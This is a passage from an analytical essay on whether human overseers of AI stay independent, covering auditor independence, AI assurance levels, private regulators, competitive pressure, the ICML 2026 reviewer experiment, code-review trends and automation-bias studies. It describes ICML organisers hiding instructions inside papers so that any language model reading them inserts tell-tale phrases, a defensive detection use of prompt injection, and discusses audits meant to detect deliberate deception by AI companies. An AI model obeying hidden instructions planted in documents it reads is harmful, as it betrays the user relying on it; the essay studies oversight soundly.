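Auditors are independent *in fact*, or "of mind", if nothing improper influences the judgement behind their opinion. They are independent *in appearance* if a sensible outsider who knew the circumstances would have no good reason to doubt that independence. An auditor whose brother runs the client's finance department might be fair and still lack independence in appearance. Another might have no ties to the client but lack independence in fact because he believes whatever its managers tell him.

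The test of what a sensible outsider would conclude comes from the accounting profession's ethics codes. IESBA, the board that writes the international code for accountants, has used it for years. Its *Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2012) requires accountants who find a serious threat to their principles to decide whether safeguards could remove it or make it acceptable, considering what "a reasonable and informed third party" would conclude. The *Code of Ethics* (2026) of ICAEW, the institute for chartered accountants in England and Wales, includes the same test and also requires accountants to have an inquiring mind and exercise professional judgement.

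Nobody can inspect an auditor's mind, so many practical rules cover what outsiders can see, such as fees. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They doubt that AI auditors could always stay below those limits, because so few companies build frontier AI.

The outsider test is easy to apply to AI tools. An informed outsider would probably worry about an inspector who relied on the inspected company's own model, and less about one whose tool came from an unrelated supplier. Accountants already regulate outside help instead of forbidding it. IESBA's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025) lists provisions on using an external expert's work that take effect on 15 December 2026.

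### Standards and assurance levels for AI

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a voluntary standard and checklist for outside evaluators of AI systems. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators who follow it must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, their pay can't depend on the results, and they choose their own methods. Bodkin and colleagues add that the standard covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but not to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

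Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicates how much confidence outsiders should place in an audit. Auditors at the lowest level take much of what the company tells them on trust, while those at the highest should be able to detect deliberate deception. Higher levels have stricter independence rules and, by very rough estimates, much higher costs.

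| Level | Time and access | Main independence rules | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; outside access to the system and a few internal documents | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the system's workings, internal records and staff | Cooling-off periods for people changing sides, varied sources of revenue, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
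| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Payment from a source other than the company; an oversight body can inspect the audit | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies | Several million dollars a year |

The January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. Several of its many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have a stake in the field's growth but also know where access usually falls short.

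Other writers focus on the terms under which evaluators work with a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too familiar with the company, and warns that they could lose independence if the company has too much control over their access, notes or records.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists legal protection for evaluators, access to models, and institutional legitimacy among the conditions for credible outside scrutiny.

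### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving private bodies the power to regulate. Governments would decide what outcomes they want, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require companies to hire one. For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator could demand data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving. The government would track accidents among each regulator's clients and could suspend or revoke a regulator's licence if its clients did badly.

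Companies could switch regulators to save money, which should push regulators to develop cheaper and better methods but could also tempt them to go easy on their clients. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk and rely on the government's checks to contain it. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

Hadfield and Clark's model needs both licensed regulators and companies that have to use them. Parts of it have reached American law. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe a California law of September 2026 that lets organisations earn official status as independent verifiers by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. The law doesn't require AI companies to hire one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have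 annual independent audits from 2028.

### Who controls the overseer's tools?

These proposals cover the overseer's ties to the company in far more detail than the overseer's own AI. The AEF-1 requirements that Brundage and Bodkin and their colleagues describe concern pay, methods, disclosure and access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible and to keep the automation auditable by others, but they set no specific rules for choosing an AI model. Read strictly, their requirement that AAL-4 teams have "no shared dependencies" might stop two teams from relying on the same model.

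They also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive for a company to share directly. An auditor would then have to judge documents she wasn't allowed to read. If the company chose and ran the summarising model, rules about fees and cooling-off periods would do little to protect her independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for AI components shared between auditor and audited system would partly address this problem.

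Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to build their own AI tools, because they think only AI can keep up with AI. Governments would control those tools indirectly, by checking the results.

### Accountability instead of a human in the loop

Some financial regulators seem to be moving in a similar direction. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. A human in the loop is a person who takes part in an AI system's individual decisions, for example by approving each one.

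The volume of decisions helps explain this view's appeal, as it does in code review. If twenty employees had to approve a bank's software decisions on 100,000 payments in a seven-hour day, they would have about five seconds for each. A named executive could instead set limits on the software, order tests on a sample of payments, and shut the system down if it performed badly. She would have good reason to do so if her job depended on the results.

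Some evidence suggests that accountability makes people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which requiring lead financial auditors to sign their findings improved the results. In both cases, though, the accountable people were close to the work. An executive who answers for thousands of decisions she never sees may respond differently.

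Institutions also tend to hold people accountable after the harm has happened. This is tolerable when mistakes are small and a bank can refund a customer, but less reassuring when someone steals an AI model, because dismissing the executive responsible won't get the model back.

### If nobody understands the work

An audit body could have no ties to the AI companies it examines. A levy on the industry could pay for it, a public agency could assign its audits, and it could be free to publish whatever it likes. But its staff could still get all their findings from an AI tool, with none of them able to explain why a finding is right.

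This body has institutional independence, but it's hard to call its auditors independent in fact, because they exercise no judgement of their own, and its verdict is only as independent as the tool. If the tool comes from an unrelated supplier and misses different things from the company's own checks, the audit could still catch faults. But somebody would have to know that the tool works, and the staff can't tell.

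Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that makes companies prove their staff understand what they are building before work can continue. Even AAL-2 interviews are mainly about how a company makes decisions. Their proposal, comprehension audits, would test a company's staff and rely on qualified auditors to judge the answers. Hadfield co-wrote the proposal, so at least one leading advocate of licensed regulators doesn't think institutional rules alone are enough.

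Defenders of the institutional view can reply that governments should judge private regulators by results. A transport ministry can count crashes without understanding a regulator's algorithm. Hadfield and Clark add that the ministry might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

This works well for frequent, visible harms, but poorly for rare ones. Suppose a regulator oversees ten companies, each with a 1% chance of a disaster each year. The chance of five years without a disaster is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the regulator is careless and lets the risk double, the chance is still 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The government therefore learns little from a clean record about which kind of regulator it has licensed. In Hadfield and Clark's own example of a rare harm, the use of AI to make biological weapons, a group of experts assesses the private regulators' testing. Their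 model still depends on people who understand the testing, but places them in a different part of the system.

They also describe two cases in which the institutions failed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely protected from liability for their errors. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, government inspectors repeatedly reported that the US aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate. The Boeing case partly supports the institutional view, because the problem persisted even though people knew about it.

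### The moral crumple zone

Making someone accountable can also be unfair. An auditor could take the blame for a faulty AI tool, as officials do for faulty algorithms. Elish calls people in this position *moral crumple zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. If a junior auditor has an hour to approve a long AI-written report that turns out to be false, her firm might dismiss her and keep the tool.

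The institutional reply is to hold people responsible only for what they can control, and to put most of the responsibility on those who choose the tools, set the deadlines and can stop the work. Comprehension audits follow this approach. Contributors answer as a group for the parts of a project they should understand, and nobody has to explain model behavior that the whole field doesn't understand. If the group fails the audit, the company must pause the affected work and fix the problem, and may not retaliate against the contributors.

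That would protect the junior auditor, but it doesn't help if nobody in the organisation understands the system. A senior executive who takes responsibility for the system has more power than the junior auditor to stop the work, but no better idea of when to do so.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a lead auditor may act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, which they see as another reason to make lead auditors sign their findings. An AI tool could take the subcontractor's place. A lead auditor can question human subcontractors about their reasoning, and an oversight body can revoke their accreditation. An AI tool has no accreditation to lose, so more depends on whether the lead auditor knows enough to refuse to sign.

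## Whether competition leaves overseers a choice

A lead auditor may know enough to refuse to sign an audit but still have to sign it, if the firm can't afford to lose the client to a rival that would sign within the week. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that competitive pressure drives organisations to delegate more to AI, asking overseers to be more careful won't achieve much. But overseers may also rely on AI because it saves effort, in which case better rules, pay or training could change what they do.

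### A trap for two companies

In this example, two software companies sell to the same buyers, and each decides whether its reviewers will check code unaided or rely on AI. The table shows a single score for each company that combines its profits and the soundness of its product, with company A's score first.

| | B checks unaided | B relies on AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks unaided** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
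| **A relies on AI** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company A relies on AI and its rival B doesn't, A can ship sooner and win some of B's customers, so A scores 4 and B scores 1. If both rely on AI, neither gains on the other and both products get worse, so each scores 2. If neither does, each scores 3. Whatever B does, A scores one point more by relying on AI, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies end up with 2 although both would prefer 3.

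The trap disappears if a company loses more than the one point it gains by relying on AI. Buyers could impose that penalty if they could see how well each company checks its code. If they took away two points' worth of business from any company that relied on AI, relying would score 2 against an unaided rival and 0 against one that also relied on AI, so both companies would check unaided. But buyers can't see how well code is checked, because software with a hidden flaw looks just like software without one.

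A rule that binds both companies has the same effect if somebody enforces it. A five-point fine deters neither company if inspectors catch one offender in ten, because the expected fine is half a point. If they catch one in four, the expected fine is 1.25 points, and both companies do better by complying.

All this assumes that relying on AI makes checking worse. People who think only AI-assisted oversight can keep up would assign the companies a payoff of more than 3 each for relying on it together. If they are right, relying on AI is a better way of working and the companies are not in a trap.

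A company might also rely on AI because it is cheaper and easier, even if it had no rivals. From outside, this company looks the same as one trapped by competition, and both would break a weakly enforced rule. But the trapped company would welcome a rule enforced on everybody, because its score would rise from 2 to 3.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

Oversight can become unaffordable even without competition. Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argued in 2025 that motivating a person to check an AI costs more as the AI gets better. They call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

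In a simple form of the model, the employer can see whether the finished work is correct but not how hard the checker worked. The AI gets each item wrong with probability *p*. The checker can pass on the AI's answer without looking, or catch any error by making an effort that is as bad for them as losing *c* in pay. If the employer pays *R* for each correct item, a checker who does nothing earns *R*(1 − *p*) per item on average, and a careful one gets *R* − *c* after subtracting the effort. The checker is better off being careful only if *R* is greater than *c*/*p*.

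Suppose a checker considers $1 fair compensation for the effort of checking an item. If the AI gets one item in ten wrong, the employer has to pay more than $10 per correct item to make checking worthwhile for the checker. If the AI gets one in a thousand wrong, the employer has to pay more than $1,000, because a checker who accepted every item without checking would still be right 999 times out of 1,000.

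Yin and colleagues show that if pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. Random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons between checkers may slow this growth but don't stop it. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying checkers to find them. An employer who planted errors in 5% of items and paid slightly more than $20 for each one caught would give the checker a reason to examine every item. This would cost about $1 an item however good the AI became, provided that the checker couldn't recognise the planted errors without checking.

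The people in the model care only about money and effort. But a doctor may check carefully for the patient's sake, and most code reviewers earn a salary that doesn't depend on each item they review. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but the model can't be used to prove it because it is one of the model's assumptions.

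The same article lists three ways a rational employer might respond. It could delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert, or drop the human check and accept occasional failures. An employer with no competitors might do any of these. Competition makes the first two harder, because a rival can adopt the better AI and undercut a company that holds back.

### Two rules for reviewers at ICML 2026

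Academic peer review is a test of what overseers do when a rule limits their use of AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 submissions in 2026, 277% more than in 2023. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the conference and a survey of its reviewers and the people who oversaw them.

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. In 2026, it assigned each main-track reviewer to one of two policies. The conservative policy kept the ban. The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand papers and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

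Authors could require that only reviewers under the ban assess their paper. They did so for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers, even though any of them who also reviewed then had to be willing to work under the ban. Reviewers were less keen on the ban. When the organisers asked for their preference, 16.2% chose the ban, 33.9% chose the permissive policy, and the rest accepted either.

The researchers randomised both papers and reviewers. They began with the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, moved a random tenth of them to the ban, and compared the two groups:

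| | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The policy made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. Area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, rated reviews written under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for review length halved that gap, which fits the finding by Goldberg and colleagues that evaluators rate padded reviews higher.

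The other comparison involved reviewers who were happy with either policy. The researchers assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy, then looked at 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. Scores for the same paper differed by an average of 0.002 points, and the area chairs' ratings showed no difference in quality.

Many reviewers had broken the rules, though. In the anonymous survey, which drew 1,486 responses, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking AI for criticisms or questions to raise (24.2%) or having it draft part of the review (16.2%). The survey excluded people whom the organisers had caught, and it over-represented reviewers who had won awards for their work.

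### What the null result leaves open

The experiment compared two policies, so its results don't prove that AI does no harm to peer review. A policy can affect reviews only through the reviewers who change their behaviour because of it. If many reviewers under the ban use AI anyway, the two groups become more alike, and the comparison understates any effect of AI.

The researchers ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classed 48.2% of the reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. The ban therefore seems to have changed who wrote the text in about 13 reviews out of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores on the same paper runs from about −0.07 to 0.07 points. By a rough calculation, if the policy affected scores only through those 13 reviews, AI could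 have shifted each of them by about half a point on the six-point scale (0.07 ÷ 0.13) without the study detecting a difference.

In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy reported using AI in some way. With a gap of 69 percentage points, the largest average effect on scores that the study could have missed is about 0.1 points, which is smaller than the detector data allow. But the survey also counts reviewers who only asked a model to explain a theorem, while the detector looks for AI-written text. Light use of AI probably had little effect on average scores, but we can't say the same about letting AI write the review. Kim and colleagues point out that the policies did change how much people used AI, so rule-breaking can't fully explain the null result.

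Even if everyone had followed the rules, the results still wouldn't cover the use of AI that most threatens independence, because neither policy allowed reviewers to hand their judgement to it. Average scores also don't measure whether reviewers caught real mistakes. If AI led several reviewers to overlook the same flaw in some papers and made them too harsh on others, the averages might not change.

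### Were the reviewers forced?

Respondents who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed heavy workloads, time pressure and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. None of these is the kind of competition in the two-company game, because a slow reviewer doesn't lose papers to a faster one. But reviewing takes time from researchers' own work, and ICML required some authors to review. One respondent wanted reviewing to feel less like "an unpaid tax on doing research".

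Most ICML reviewers under the ban on AI said they had reviewed without it. Of all the non-users who gave reasons, 61.7% cited the policy. If they were telling the truth, the workload left them a choice. Of the reviewers who used AI, 76.3% said it saved them time. It would have saved many of the non-users time too, but they could manage without it. Much of the reliance on AI at ICML therefore looks like a choice made for convenience under pressure.

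The ban also shows how hard it is to sell unaided review when buyers can't tell whether AI was used. When authors had demanded the ban, Pangram classed only about half of their papers' reviews as human-written. It may have misjudged some, since such detectors often mistake human reviews polished by AI for AI-written ones. Still, the authors had no way of knowing whether their reviews were unaided.

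ICML's organisers tried to enforce the ban by hiding instructions in each paper for any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in its output. They flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 offending reviewers. The penalty was severe, but if 22.5% of reviewers broke the ban, the organisers caught perhaps one offender in fifteen. Some respondents complained that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Those honest reviewers are in the same position as the company that scores 1.

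Academic fields differ in how far they restrict AI. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, examined the published policies of 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals in May 2026 and found that 21% of the conferences and 58% of the journals prohibited reviewers from using AI. Rising submissions haven't forced these journals to give up their bans, but ICML's experience suggests that many of their reviewers may not obey them.

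### Fewer comments per line of code

Code reviewers have less control over their workload, because it depends on how much code other people submit. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, looking at how much code contributors produced and how much attention human reviewers gave it. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%.

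People still reviewed nearly 80% of the changes with no detectable AI involvement, about the same as in early 2024. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the others.

Review comments fell less per change than per line. Going by the study's monthly figures, reviewers left about 1.45 comments on each change they reviewed in early 2024 and about 1.1 in June 2026, roughly a quarter fewer. Over the same period, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600, or to 770 if it involved AI. Most of the decline per line therefore comes from larger changes. The line counts include automatically generated files, which hardly anyone reads closely, so some of the growth may have added little to the reviewers' work.

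The size of the review gap also depends on how the researchers weight the repositories. Their main figures pool all changes, so the busiest repositories count the most. In those figures, people review AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of eight percentage points. The gap disappears when the researchers instead weight repositories by their number of regular contributors.

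The same problem affects the study's results for "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. In the full sample, the share of their changes that a person reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. Among repositories that were active throughout, it was still 44%, so much of the apparent drop comes from changes in which repositories were in the sample.

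The split between AI-assisted and other changes is also unreliable. The researchers found traces of AI in 17% of changes, but programmers can use AI without leaving any. The "other" group must therefore include some AI-written code, which may help explain why comments fell there too.

These figures are good evidence that human attention hasn't kept up with the volume of code. They don't show that competition caused this, or that reviewers replaced their own judgement with AI's. Reviewers might comment less for many other reasons, including that the code has improved.

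Newman and colleagues come closer to explaining why reviewers turn to AI. Their interviews suggest that developers adopt AI review because the number of pull requests is growing. The survey correlations alone could also mean that AI review makes the volume harder to manage, and the researchers say they can't establish causation.

Management at the firm that He and colleagues studied ordered developers to double their output using AI, but the developers chose when to adopt it and how heavily to use it, so this is not a clear case of compulsion. Pull requests per developer nearly doubled, but only ten months after the announcement, and the change linked to the date of the order itself was small. Output rose as developers gained experience with AI. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase.

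The order therefore seems to have mattered less than its name suggests. But the reviewers had less choice than the developers, because their workload doubled whether or not they had wanted developers to use AI to write the code. Automated review overtook human review in coverage soon after the order.

### Reading code inside AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI compete intensely, and the people there who decide how much code to produce also decide how to check it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. At Anthropic, the share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

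AI has also taken over work beyond coding. Anthropic classed 26% of its research and development in August 2026 as work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do this without understanding the work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has said that Anthropic is moving towards running hundreds or thousands of agents at once, with people monitoring them only "by exception".

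Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who said he barely looks at raw code, also wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. His wording suggests that they rely on models partly out of compulsion, because they are losing the ability to do otherwise, and partly for convenience, because they are losing the will.

Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, sees less choice. He wrote that "we have really no choice but to ask another astra" (one of OpenAI's Astra models) to read or use what the first one produces. He says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. If the output is too long for anyone to read, he is right that an individual researcher has no choice, but the company chose to produce that much.

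Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* quotes staff from internal discussions. The employee who had "no idea what I've been up to anymore" doesn't say that anyone forced them to work this way. Another employee describes asking Claude for the small favours that colleagues used to do for one another, because Claude is faster and "creates zero debt". This employee turns to Claude for convenience, but regrets what it replaced.

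Anthropic says that it doesn't reward staff for how many lines of code they write and that human review has become "a new bottleneck". It could remove the bottleneck by merging less code, but it now also has Claude review every proposed change. We would expect this from a company that feels it can't risk slowing down, but also from one that simply likes working faster.

Anthropic's stated position is what a trapped player in the two-company game would say. The company expects that it would slow or pause frontier development if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it, but it argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in front.

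However, Anthropic risks little by making this offer while no system exists to verify a slowdown. The offer also concerns the pace of AI development as a whole, whereas a company could keep training new models and still refuse to merge code that none of its staff understood. This would slow the company down, but nobody outside the companies knows how far it would fall behind, so it's hard to say whether competition rules this out.

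### Telling compulsion from convenience

The evidence suggests that they matter at different levels, though it isn't enough to put a percentage on each. Individual overseers mostly face too much work, and how much choice this leaves them depends on the job. An ICML reviewer could usually finish a review without AI, so most reliance there seems to be for convenience. A code reviewer whose load has doubled may be unable to read everything carefully, which makes some use of AI close to compulsory unless the company hires more reviewers or merges less code.

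Even then, reviewers don't have to approve changes without comment once the AI has looked at them. A reviewer short of time could use AI to find the riskiest changes and read those closely. Convenience, or the low rewards for vigilance that Bastani and Cachon describe, may explain why many reviewers don't do this.

Competition mainly affects the people who set the workload. It gives the heads of AI companies a reason, probably a strong one, to produce more than their staff can read. The evidence for this is largely their own statements, which deserve some suspicion because a company that prefers to move fast has a motive to blame its rivals.

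An experiment that varied reviewers' workload while keeping the rules the same would give better evidence. ICML randomised its policies but not the number of papers each reviewer received. A conference could assign two papers to some reviewers and six to others, give both groups the same AI tools, and record how each group used them. If the reviewers with two papers delegated just as much of their judgement to the tools, lack of time would not be the main cause.

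For organisations, the best comparison is with overseers who have no rivals. A regulator can't lose customers to a faster regulator, although a fixed budget and a growing pile of documents may still push it to use AI. If regulators came to rely on AI as quickly as the companies they oversee, competition between overseers would explain little. If regulators held back while audit firms competing for clients didn't, the two-company trap would be a much more likely cause.

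## Whether people still catch errors when an AI advises them

Overseers who rely on AI, whether out of necessity or for convenience, remain a useful check only if they notice when it is wrong. Two forms of automation bias can keep them from noticing. In a *commission error*, a person acts on wrong advice even though better evidence is available. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

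The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied these errors in aviation in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half the students also had an automated aid that told them when to press and which button. The aid missed six of the events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

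Students without the aid caught an average of 97% of the six events it failed to flag, while students with it caught 59%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both over-reliance on machines and failure to check their advice as problems of attention. People have limited attention and give less of it to whatever a machine seems to be handling.

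### Why overall accuracy can't measure independence

A reviewer can catch more errors with an AI tool while becoming a weaker check on the tool. As an invented example, suppose a report contains 50 errors, and a reviewer working alone catches 35 of them, or 70%. With a tool that flags 45 of the 50, she confirms 95% of those but catches only 30% of the five it missed, for a total of about 44.

| | Errors | Caught alone | Caught with AI |
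|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by the tool** | 45 | 31.5 | 42.75 |
| **Missed by the tool** | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | 50 | 35 | 44.25 |

Her detection rate on the errors the tool missed, where she is the only safeguard, has fallen from 70% to 30%. Her checking still seems to have improved, because the tool raises her total from 35 to about 44.

She would catch slightly more errors, 45 in total, if she approved every flag unread and looked at nothing else. If she instead kept her old 70% rate on the errors the tool missed, she would catch about 46. The total is therefore nearly the same whether a reviewer is still alert or adds nothing.

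The difference matters when the tool gets worse. If it flagged only 20 of the 50 errors in an unfamiliar kind of report, she would catch 0.95 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 28, fewer than she used to catch alone. At these rates, she catches more errors with the tool than without it only if it flags at least 31 of the 50.

The flight experiment had a similar result. Students with the aid handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They handled about eleven more events correctly where the aid was right and about six fewer where it failed. A student who always followed the aid would have handled 88 correctly.

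To measure independence of judgement, researchers have to look at cases in which the AI is wrong. Ideally, they also know what each person would have concluded alone, so they can calculate how often people keep a right answer when the AI offers a wrong one. Someone who always copies the AI would score zero, however accurate the AI is.

### Doctors who receive bad advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer, the doctor kept it in 31 of 48 cases and abandoned it in the other 17, about a third.

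The study's figures imply that the AI was right about 87.5% of the time. Doctors who copied all its answers would have scored higher than those who used their own judgement. Similarly, the reviewer in the invented example would have caught more errors by approving every flag.

Citations seemed to make wrong answers more persuasive. Doctors kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomise the citations. Doctors who already doubted their first answer may have been more likely to see support for the AI's.

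Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%.

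If the planted errors lowered scores only on the three affected cases, the average loss on those cases was about 23 percentage points. The loss was probably larger among doctors who read the bad advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% consulted ChatGPT. The trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, because both groups had access to AI. It also had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the course helped somewhat.

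*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

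Other specialists have resisted bad advice more successfully. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 observations with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

That percentage is better calculated from the AI's errors alone, though, since nobody can adopt an AI error when the AI is right. This gives 12 harmful adoptions out of 120 errors, or 10%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also divides by all assessments. Medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI estimate in 38 of 560 assessments, which the study reports as an automation bias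 rate of about 7%. By the same measure, the rate among the dermatologists was only 2% (17 out of 736), even though they gave up 35% of the right answers that were at risk.

In the tumour-cell study, too, advice did more harm than good. The experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches were wrong.

### Checking published research with ChatGPT

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to oversight than a doctor's diagnosis of a written case, because it involved checking other people's work. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, find coding errors and propose further statistical tests.

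Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. Members of the AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the paper, data or code themselves. These teams resemble an overseer who sees the work only through an AI's account of it.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
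| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the paper's claims) as human-only teams, a statistically significant difference. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. The assisted teams weren't significantly faster, although members later said in focus groups that ChatGPT had sped things up.

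Omission errors could explain the gap if ChatGPT drew the teams' attention away from the serious mistakes. In that case, the assisted teams that used ChatGPT least should have found more errors than the heavier users. They found fewer, though that difference could also be due to chance. The gap was also much smaller for errors the organisers had identified beforehand. Assisted teams missed about four percentage points more of these than human-only teams, a difference that is again within the range of chance. All three groups did badly on this measure, and the average team missed 85% of the known errors.

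The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that access to ChatGPT reduced the number of major errors found, but not that people deferred to it. The teams worked in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the AI-led results are weak evidence of what current models could do. A stronger assistant would probably point out more major errors, but people using it might also check less carefully.

### 100,000 women in Sweden

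The best evidence that AI can improve professional checking comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan without AI, or to AI-supported screening. The AI sorted scans by risk, sending most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

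Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly received a negative result, was 98.5% both with and without AI. Radiologists also had fewer scans to read with AI.

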